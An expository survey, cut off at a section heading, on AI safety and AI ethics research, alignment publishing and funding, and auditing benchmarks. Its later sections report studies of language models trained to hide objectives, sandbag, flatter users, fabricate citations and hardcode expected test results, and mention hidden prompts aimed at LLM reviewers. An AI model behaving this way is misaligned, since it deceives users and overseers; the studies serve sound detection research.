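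Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and in industries such as tobacco they usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so critics may not regard the team as neutral. Their examples are public and easy to check, but work on present harm could have continued with less support than it would have received otherwise.

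The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All participants then rated various risks.

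The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which people in every group considered more likely. In the second experiment, these headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, the closest result to a distraction effect. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

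This is good evidence against one version of the argument, in which frightening headlines make the public forget about present harm. But the participants didn't have to divide anything up, while a foundation with one grant to give or a student choosing a doctoral subject has to leave something out. Nobody has yet shown how often they choose between safety and ethics rather than between one of those and something else.

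### Are ethics recommendations too broad?

Safety researchers and engineers, in turn, complain that ethics researchers may ask for justice or inclusion, but an engineer can't put "justice" into a training program without knowing what to measure. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

Roytburg and Miller cite a related criticism by Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. Munn calls the ethical principles published by governments and companies meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are so vague that a company can interpret them to suit itself, they have little effect on how the industry works, and nobody enforces them. In one experiment that Munn discusses, telling software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics made no noticeable difference to their decisions. In another study, people at five companies all agreed that ethics was important, but none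 took it into account when developing AI.

This is an argument against official principles, but much AI ethics research isn't about writing principles. Ethics researchers have also developed audits for bias and standard forms for documenting datasets and models. Munn recommends more auditing too, along with broader work on systems of oppression, which is unlikely to satisfy an engineer who wants narrower instructions. Munn also calls the principles a "dangerous distraction" from better uses of money and people, so critics of ethics guidelines use the distraction argument as well.

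Some vagueness is also unavoidable, because there are several reasonable ways to measure fairness and a system often can't satisfy them all. For example, a lender might have two groups of 100 loan applicants, with 20 people in group A and 40 in group B who would fail to repay. Its system flags 20 people in A and 40 in B as bad risks, and is right about half of them in each group. By that measure, it treats the groups equally. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 80 reliable people in A (12.5%) and 20 of the 60 in B (33%). An engineer can change the system to reduce this difference, but that usually makes its flags more accurate for one group than the other. People have to decide which kind of equality matters more.

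Safety researchers face the same difficulty when they try to align a system with "human values", which nobody has managed to write down either. The scoping argument is therefore a fair reason to ask for more specific proposals, but not to ignore ethics research.

### Shared communities or shared problems

To bring the communities together, Roytburg and Miller propose conference tracks, workshops and events for doctoral students that would require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides. They praise the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new body that covers both fields, but note that even its call for papers puts the two in separate tracks. They also want benchmarks that test both whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly.

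Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together on "bridging problems", questions that both fields already study, rather than merge. They doubt that a merger is feasible, since the two communities have different priorities and funders. They also aren't sure it is desirable, because separate groups may explore ideas that a merged one would drop.

AI safety and AI ethics share quite a few research topics. Both fields study how models behave on data unlike their training data, for example. Safety researchers mostly measure how much worse a model performs, and ethics researchers measure whether it becomes less fair. A team that moved a medical system from one hospital to another could measure both in the same experiment by recording errors for each group of patients.

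Test validity is another problem the two fields share, and it is familiar in interpretability. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a negation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity is for the two fields to develop a joint account of what tests can establish.

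They also recommend studying how safeguards interfere with one another. Laura Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety team and an ethics team that worked separately could each report success while undoing part of the other's work. Jha and colleagues similarly argue that progress on one ideal of alignment can set back another, and studying how safeguards interfere gives researchers a way to measure that conflict.

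Existing attempts to bridge the fields, however, focus on some topics and neglect others. About 30% of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None deal with robustness to attacks, which 20% of the disengaged papers cover. Only six of the 163 papers that engage with the other field discuss whether AI systems that are safe individually will be safe together. So far, researchers have mostly connected the fields when discussing values and governance, and rarely when building or testing systems.

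Nobody has tested either remedy. Working on shared problems takes fewer resources and doesn't require researchers to agree about which harm matters most. But they have to know that the other field studies the same problem, and judging by the figures on references, many don't seem to. A shared venue could help. Requiring joint authorship seems less promising, because teams could meet the requirement by adding a name. The two proposals also overlap, since a benchmark that tests both safety and fairness is a shared problem. Such a benchmark should report the two results separately, or a good score on one could hide a bad score on the other.

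### Experiments on people

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who both worked at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that alignment researchers also need help from psychologists and other social scientists. Many plans for alignment involve asking people which actions or answers are better and training a system on their judgements. Such a plan can fail even if the machine learning works perfectly, because people have biases, lack knowledge and can be misled.

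Irving and Askell's main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which was more truthful and useful. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find the right answer alone can still recognise a bad argument once an opponent points out the flaw. But a biased judge may reward arguments that appeal to the bias, and training would then produce systems good at making them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only with judges above a certain level of ability, and nobody knew whether people reach it.

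A simple calculation shows why the level matters. Suppose three judges decide independently by majority vote, and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

The majority is right 64.8% of the time if $p$ is 0.6, but only 35.2% of the time if $p$ is 0.4, so adding judges reduces accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right.

In 2019 AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people take their place. In one trial, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, with one of them lying. The judge could not see the photograph, except for a single pixel that each debater revealed at the end. The honest debater usually won, because each reply forced the liar to commit to claims about a smaller part of the picture. But Irving and Askell didn't trust the result,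 because a judge could have asked both debaters to describe as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a human liar and perhaps easy for an AI system.

In another trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. When judges could ask questions in a later debate, they identified the liar correctly. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists because experimental psychologists know how to detect and avoid such problems. They thought aligning a very capable system might eventually take tens of thousands of people and millions of short judgements. OpenAI began to recruit for this work, and Irving and Askell advertised full-time positions for social scientists.

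Several teams have since run experiments of this kind, some of them with researchers who had earlier studied grammar in neural networks. Alicia Parrish, a linguist, and Samuel Bowman had both helped create BLiMP. In 2022 they and five colleagues showed people one argument for the right answer to a difficult reading question and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make people more accurate. In 2023 Bowman, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters reply to each other over several rounds. Judges who had not read the text were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one adviser, who might be lying. The next year Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

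These results answer part of the 2019 question. People can judge some debates well, and the format matters a great deal. But all three studies used reading questions with known answers, while Irving and Askell wanted to know whether good judgement carries over to moral questions and to subjects that no person fully understands. Language models can now debate fluently, so experimenters no longer need people to play the debaters, but they still need human judges.

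Irving and Askell mostly set aside the question of whose judgement should count, because they considered it hard enough to align AI with a single person. With thousands of judges, somebody has to choose them and decide what to do when they disagree. Ethics researchers have experience with this through participatory methods, in which the people a system will affect help design it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found these methods almost entirely absent from safety research.

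## Where alignment research is published, reviewed and funded

Irving and Askell wanted to hire social scientists at OpenAI, not at a university. This was typical of AI safety, which developed mostly in companies, charities and online forums. Researchers there could work quickly on questions that few academic reviewers would have recognised, but often without outside checks. In October 2026 a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research opened to all authors. Its editors made choices almost opposite to those of BlackboxNLP's founders.

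### How the field grew outside universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. A few academics took up similar questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. But *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that most academics dismissed the subject until recently. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, recalled that they considered it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared their wariness to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

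Universities also offered less pay and computing power than companies. A doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Researchers who wanted to avoid the constraints of both companies and universities often joined non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. The field also trained its own newcomers. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers entered through the MATS programme, where applications rose about twentyfold in three years.

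In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, described this community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They identified four practices that sustain it: building a community online through forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers, and running prize competitions.

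Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on reducing risks from AI. The student takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers on the same forums after work. The student never has to persuade anyone who doubts the community's starting assumptions. Forecasts and prizes strengthen this effect. A forecast that very capable AI is close makes the community's career advice seem more urgent, and a prize can draw people to the questions its sponsor considers important.

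This describes one community in detail but doesn't compare it to others. It doesn't show, for example, that AI safety is more closed than NLP, where researchers have also been citing other fields less and less.

### The forum as a form of peer review

In 2018 the team behind LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum for technical research. They wrote that they might have started a journal or conference two decades earlier, but that an online forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. The forum began with 50 to 100 members. Anyone else could post on LessWrong, and a member might then promote the post to the forum. By the forum's third anniversary, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

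Speed is the clearest advantage of forums. When AAAI, a large society for AI research, invited alignment papers for its 2026 conference, authors had to submit by 1 August 2025 and got a decision on 8 November, 99 days later. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. On a forum, an author can get criticism the same day, and everyone can read the criticism and the reply. Conference reviewers usually write for the authors and the committee, and readers never see much of what they notice.

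The forum also published work on questions that suited no existing conference. One of its first series of posts, by two MIRI researchers, was about "embedded agency". Standard theories of decision-making treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it is reasoning about, so it could alter itself, and it can't hold a complete model of a world that includes it. In 2018, a paper on this with no experiments and no improved benchmark score would have had trouble getting accepted at a machine learning conference.

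However, the criticism on forums is uneven. The founders of the new journal complain that experts closely read only the most popular posts. A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* doubted that typical forum readers knew enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to address the problem in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* by reviewing posts themselves to learn what peer review for alignment might look like.

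Joining the Alignment Forum is another obstacle. A researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment research isn't enough. Academics who dislike LessWrong's other content, or have never heard of it, are unlikely to go to that trouble. Some safety researchers outside universities, in turn, don't publish in academic venues. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons they gave: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write academic papers, and they were too busy.

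A small group with shared worries may also read too much into its results. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers hoped to find language and sometimes saw it in weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues wanted stricter experiments on scheming because they took the risk seriously.

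Forum readers can find a hole in an argument quickly, but rerunning an experiment may take weeks and earns little credit. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. When none of $n$ papers meets a criterion, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Navaie uses is

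$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{10+1.96^2} \approx 27.8\%.$$

Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a new paper in any field can rarely cite a replication of itself. Measuring how often anyone checks alignment results would require following papers for some years after publication and comparing them with papers from another field. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone, though a larger study with a second coder is under way. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations.

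### How the Alignment Journal reviews papers

Two managing editors, the physicist Jess Riedel and the former government research scientist Dan MacKinlay, have led the effort to start the journal. *An alignment journal coming soon* promised rapid review of foundational research that existing venues serve badly. At first, the editors took papers only by invitation. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit.

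The editors pay reviewers, which few journals do. While planning the journal, they published a possible pay schedule. A reviewer would earn \$100 plus \$20 a page, or double that for an excellent review. They would also earn \$100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline, and \$300 for writing a public summary. For a 20-page paper, a standard review delivered a week early would earn \$600, and an excellent review delivered two weeks early with a summary would earn \$1,500. The editors considered an average of about \$3,000 per paper reasonable, since the research behind a typical American paper costs \$50,000 to \$200,000.

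The editors had tried a simpler version of the payments for the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference called ODYSSEY, at about \$850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. The conference deadline may explain the promptness just as well as the money does. The editors also foresee that reviewers may dispute the ratings of their work, that editors may favour friends, and that some government employees and foreign students can't accept payment. They plan to let reviewers give the money to charity instead, and say they will drop the payments if they do more harm than good.

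The public summary appears next to the abstract of each published paper. In it, a reviewer explains the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it. At most venues, readers learn only that reviewers accepted the paper. Authors don't have to agree with the summary, but they may withdraw the paper if they can't accept the wording. This gives them some power to soften the summary, although the editors report very little conflict over summaries in the ODYSSEY trial.

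Reviewers remain anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors. The editors plan to name the reviewers once the journal accepts the paper, unless they object. Authors must post their manuscript on a public preprint server under their own names before submitting it, whereas the ACL for years barred authors from posting preprints during review. The journal lists papers under review on its website so that researchers can volunteer to review the ones that interest them.

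Rolling submission helps editors match papers with expert reviewers. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers from a conference in a neighbouring field, dropped its single yearly deadline the week after the Alignment Journal opened. Its editors explained that when they had to assign hundreds of papers at once, they often chose reviewers for their availability rather than their expertise.

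### A claim that outlasts the model

The Alignment Journal's most restrictive rule is that a paper's main claim must still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark is removed. Theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments can meet this requirement, and the journal welcomes experiments that examine such a claim.

The home page of the Alignment Journal lists four papers under review, and one of them, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, is a good illustration. A person wants an AI agent to act but can't approve every step, so a panel of other AI systems votes on each proposed action. The panel members may have the wrong goals, and each votes only for what benefits it. Let $u$ be the person's expected gain from an action, compared with a default policy, and let $u_i$ be the gain for panel member $i$. Suppose that

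$$u = \sum_i w_i u_i + r,$$

where none of the weights $w_i$ is negative, and $r$ is never negative for any action the agent could propose. If every member votes yes, no $u_i$ is negative, so the person doesn't lose either.

A person who cares about speed and security might have a panel of two members, one who cares only about speed and one who cares only about security. Neither member shares the person's goals, but an action that both approve can't make the person worse off. To tolerate $k$ votes against an action, the equation must still hold, with new weights if necessary, after any $k$ members are removed. With two members of each kind, the person could safely overrule one objection. The paper also describes experiments with existing models, but the theorem doesn't depend on those models.

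Under this rule, the editors reject benchmark and dataset papers without sending them to reviewers. They also reject interpretability studies that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. For now, they are unlikely to review work on cognitive science, human–AI interaction, or the ethics, governance and social effects of AI. They make an exception for rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems.

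Under these rules the editors would presumably have declined BLiMP and MIB, the benchmarks that let linguists and interpretability researchers compare results. They might have accepted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, because the argument that a probe can succeed by memorising words doesn't depend on any one network. They would probably have declined the 2016 agreement study too. The rule is meant to keep out short-lived results like that study's conclusion about language models, but the next team used the study's test sentences to correct the conclusion.

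BlackboxNLP's founders began with broad entry and shared data, and hoped to agree on methods later. The Alignment Journal's editors want to set a strict standard first and may widen the scope afterwards.

They give two main reasons. The first is that they can only judge work their board understands, and the eight senior editors are strongest in mathematical and theoretical work. The second is that a new journal has to earn a reputation, which is easier with a clear and narrow purpose. This mattered less for BlackboxNLP, because a workshop at EMNLP benefits from some of the conference's reputation. The first reason is less convincing for cognitive science than for governance, because one senior editor, Andrew Saxe, is a professor of theoretical neuroscience who works on mathematical models of how people acquire concepts, and Geoffrey Irving, who had argued that alignment needs psychologists,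 is on the advisory board.

Readers of the early announcements raised several objections on LessWrong. One thought "alignment" was the wrong name for a journal about theoretical AI safety, because some of that work concerns systems that would be safe whatever their values. Another, who thought the main open questions were philosophical, asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy. The team had not decided, though the scope they later published includes moral philosophy. A third reader thought the announcement assumed the worldview of LessWrong and might put off other academics, and the team agreed to use more conventional words.

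The most substantial objection was about replication. Someone asked whether the journal would accept experiments based on their design, before anyone knew the results, so that disappointing findings would also be published. The team replied that bias against such findings probably matters less in theoretical work. They also had no plans to publish replications of experiments. The journal's later scope is broader and invites refutations of published results, counterexamples, and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason. But a researcher who successfully reproduces an alignment experiment will probably still have to publish it elsewhere, whereas BlackboxNLP now has a track for reproductions.

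### Other ways to bring disciplines together

The journal isn't the only attempt to organise the field, and most of the others admit a wider range of people:

| Programme | What it provides | Whom it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | A meeting with published papers, first held in Paris in 2025 | Researchers in AI safety, AI ethics and policy |
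| FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops | Meetings in several countries, with one in Seoul planned for 2026 | Machine learning researchers from universities and companies, and some policymakers |
| The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute | Grants and computing power, with an initial £15 million in 2025 | Specialists in cryptography, complexity theory, economics, cognitive science, interpretability and other fields |
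| The Singapore Consensus | A list of research priorities that more than 100 people agreed in 2025 | Mostly technical AI researchers, from universities, companies and governments |

These programmes serve different purposes. The Singapore Consensus sorts technical problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment, but it is not binding and provides no funding. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, mainly helps people meet. The Alignment Project can pay a cryptographer or psychologist to spend a year or more on an alignment problem, which is a stronger incentive than a workshop invitation. A psychologist funded this way would then need somewhere to publish, and the Alignment Journal is an unlikely choice for now.

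### Who pays

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' contributions, paid for the journal's first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed more. Much of the field outside companies relies on similar philanthropic donors, many with ties to effective altruism. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reported that Coefficient had given more than \$205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", a category that includes policy work as well as alignment.

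When a few donors pay for most of a field, they can influence what people study without giving any instructions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability partly to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. A field that depends on a few donors can also lose funding suddenly. The FTX Future Fund made at least \$18.7 million in AI safety grants in the first eight months of 2022. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and some recipients had to return their money.

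Totals for the whole field are much less reliable than figures for single donors. One hand-compiled public list of grants adds up to about \$764 million from 2005 to mid-2026, with governments overtaking philanthropists around 2023. But that total includes large government programmes, such as the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, which spend money on many things besides alignment research. The same list assigns only about \$1 million to interpretability, although Saphra and Wiegreffe describe charities giving millions for mechanistic interpretability alone. Many grants support a whole organisation, so the compiler has to choose a category for them. The list also leaves out research that companies fund themselves.

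A single grant can also distort the trend. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from \$6.6 million in 2016 to \$43.2 million in 2017. Most of the increase came from one \$30 million grant to OpenAI, which was for general support rather than a particular safety project.

### Papers that AI helped to write

At all venues, authors can now produce papers much faster than reviewers can read them. Most reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and Transformer reports that they increasingly leave the reviewing to ChatGPT. ICML condemned this practice on its publication ethics page. It also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model.

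The Alignment Journal could easily receive too many papers because it asks for theorems, and AI systems can now prove very difficult ones. Proof-checking software can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit any real AI system, which is often harder to judge in alignment. At about \$3,000 a paper, every hundred weak submissions that reached reviewers would cost the journal about \$300,000.

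The journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely. Riedel expects that editors can reject poor submissions by hand in the short term, before they reach reviewers, but doesn't know how soon editors will need automated tools. One LessWrong reader suggested requiring a deposit that authors would lose if reviewers judged their paper worthless. The team worried that universities would find this strange. They pointed out that *Quantum*, a physics journal that charges about \$700 but readily waives the fee, had not been overrun with bad papers. This is only mildly reassuring, because for most of *Quantum*'s ten years nobody could generate a plausible theory paper in an afternoon.

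The Alignment Journal already requires authors to post their manuscripts under their own names. This probably discourages careless submissions, but it doesn't show that an author understands the proof.

### Models that outsiders can't study

Better reviewing won't help if reviewers can't access the system a paper describes. Companies keep the best language models closed, and Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study them. Even inside the companies, some employees report having little more access than academics do. If a company publishes a safety result about a model it hasn't released, nobody outside can rerun the experiment, and a finding on a weaker public model may not carry over to the unreleased one.

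Companies also choose what to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff examined research before release, and that their comments were mostly about how it would look. A former researcher there said that claims about the benefits of AI had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but any company with a product to sell would have the incentive they describe. Researchers may also never begin projects they expect trouble with, and those projects leave no rejected papers as evidence.

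The Alignment Journal's preference for theory partly avoids this problem, since a mathematician can check a proof without access to a company's model. But somebody still has to test whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the strongest systems, and only the companies can do that or let others do it. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, so that researchers with dangerous or commercially secret details could still open their evidence to some outside scrutiny. Drug regulators similarly inspect trial data that a manufacturer doesn't publish. A journal could ask for such an inspection before accepting a paper, but it can't make a company agree to one.

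## Does the interpretability case carry over to alignment?

Someone who wants alignment researchers to build on one another's work could point to interpretability and argue as follows:

1. Shared tests, venues and words brought researchers from different disciplines together.
2. Because of this, their results accumulated.
3. Alignment research lacks these things but could have them.
4. Alignment resembles interpretability in the respects that matter.

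All four premises are partly true. The last one causes the most trouble, because a language model can behave differently when someone is testing it.

### Did shared tests bring the disciplines together?

Interpretability may have grown because of the models rather than the tests. Mosbach and colleagues point out that transformers dominated the years they studied, and that their results might look completely different in another period. BERT, a transformer that Google released in October 2018, was free to download and soon became standard in NLP. Linguists and engineers may have come to ask similar questions because they were studying the same model.

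Powerful models that anyone could download can't explain the early years, because the dates don't fit. Linzen and colleagues ran the agreement test on LSTMs in 2016. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place about three weeks after BERT appeared, so researchers had written their submissions without it. But such models probably explain more of the conference track's growth after 2020 than the agreement test does.

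Safety funders' money came later still, and it mainly affected relations between the NLP and mechanistic communities. The two communities quarrelled in 2023, began to write papers together, and then built MIB, partly with a safety funder's money. Their cooperation produced this shared test, but the argument requires the test to come first.

Shared words did the least. The communities started working together without clearing up the confusion that Saphra and Wiegreffe found over "mechanistic".

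### Did the results accumulate?

Within about two years, the agreement studies did well on all four checks for a cumulative field. Interpretability as a whole did worse. Mechanistic researchers overlooked much of the work on probing, and researchers had no common score for circuit-finding methods until 2025.

In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues found that interpretability researchers still hadn't settled what the field should aim for or how to measure its success. As one consequence outside the field, they described the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz telling a British parliamentary committee in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. They called this false, but a field without agreed standards can't easily refute such a claim.

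Results accumulated best where researchers shared test sentences, which fits the argument, but those researchers also shared conferences and often worked in two fields.

### A hidden objective as a shared test

The agreement test was useful because everyone accepted the right answers, anyone could run it, and a model that relied on a shortcut would fail on sentences with attractors. Alignment researchers can't write a test like that for a company's latest model, because nobody knows for certain what the model is aiming for. But they can train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether other people find it. Researchers call this a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

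Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to please its reward model, the program that rates a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of them found it. The teams could choose from several techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder.

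Unlike most interpretability benchmarks, this experiment had a known answer. But it involved only four teams and one model, and the same people could not repeat it once they knew the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each run without knowing the answer. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own auditing game, which compared ten ways of detecting models that do badly on purpose. The teams in that game could not identify such models just by questioning them.

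*AuditBench* turned the game into a public benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others invent citations about AI safety. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

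An AI agent then questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. The agent made 16 attempts for every combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
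| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful conditions, a second AI model helped by writing many varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

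Among the models trained on documents, tools that use a model's internals helped the agent audit the easiest ones, raising its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders had one clear success, with a model hostile to AI regulation. The agent found this hostility in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, but in 15 when the second model helped it write beginnings for the audited model's answers.

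The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use good evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder produced a feature about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. The scores therefore depend on the agent's skill as well as the tool's quality, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

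### Is it better to look inside or to ask?

A tool can also seem useful when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate what a tool reveals from what the model would say if asked. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on up to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models explained their rule truthfully, a third gave no explanation, and a third confidently described a rule they did not use. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and had to predict the rest.

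When the models' answers were truthful, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When their answers were uninformative or gave a false rule, the gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision about it. If $\mathrm{Acc}^{\star}$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the information in brackets, then

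$$\mathrm{Acc}^{\star}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{\star}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

Here $I$ measures how much someone who already has everything else can learn about the decision from the tool's output. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If $I$ is zero, the tool is useless for this purpose, even if its output looks interesting. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks served a similar purpose for probes.

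### How the planting affects the search

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. To test this, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, the models showed the quirk about equally often. The tools still found it far more easily in some models than in others, and no training method consistently made quirks the easiest to find.

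Most researchers plant a behaviour with a short round of extra training at the end. When Szablewski and colleagues worked it into an earlier stage of the model's normal training, which is more realistic, the tools often had more trouble. The tools had much more trouble with models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers. A tool's success on ordinary model organisms may therefore be weak evidence of how it would do on a behaviour nobody planted.

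*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) then re-examined both sets of models and found that planting a behaviour had damaged many of them. In 80 of the *Pando* models, general conversation scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and the models' written reasoning had become easy to tell from the original's. Retraining them with another method repaired much of the damage.

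The damage affected the search too. The logit lens is a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, it found the quirk more easily in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the weights of the trained model and the original,

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}},$$

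where a smaller $q$ means less damage but also less of the planted behaviour.

More realistic training often made a quirk harder to find, but less damage made it easier to find with at least one tool. So we can't yet say whether *AuditBench* makes auditing look too easy or too hard.

As cumulative research, though, this went very well. Zhong and colleagues released their models in April 2026, and Szablewski and colleagues released theirs in July. By October a team at another university had tested both sets, found a fault and proposed a fix. David Bau, who was on that team, had also helped create MIB. Alignment researchers already have a shared test of this kind and are correcting it, so the third premise is partly out of date.

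### Can people who disagree about ends share a test?

Alignment researchers pursue different goals, as linguists and engineers did in interpretability research. But the linguists and engineers agreed that "the keys are" is grammatically correct, and no claim about what an AI system should value is as uncontroversial.

Auditing tests avoid much of this problem, because people can use the same tools to search for whatever worries them. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in models' medical reasoning. One model favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose lower doses for Asian patients. An ethics researcher could test tools on these models while a safety researcher used the ones with secret loyalties, and they could still compare how well each tool worked. Agreement sentences served linguists and engineers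 in much the same way.

### Models that recognise a test

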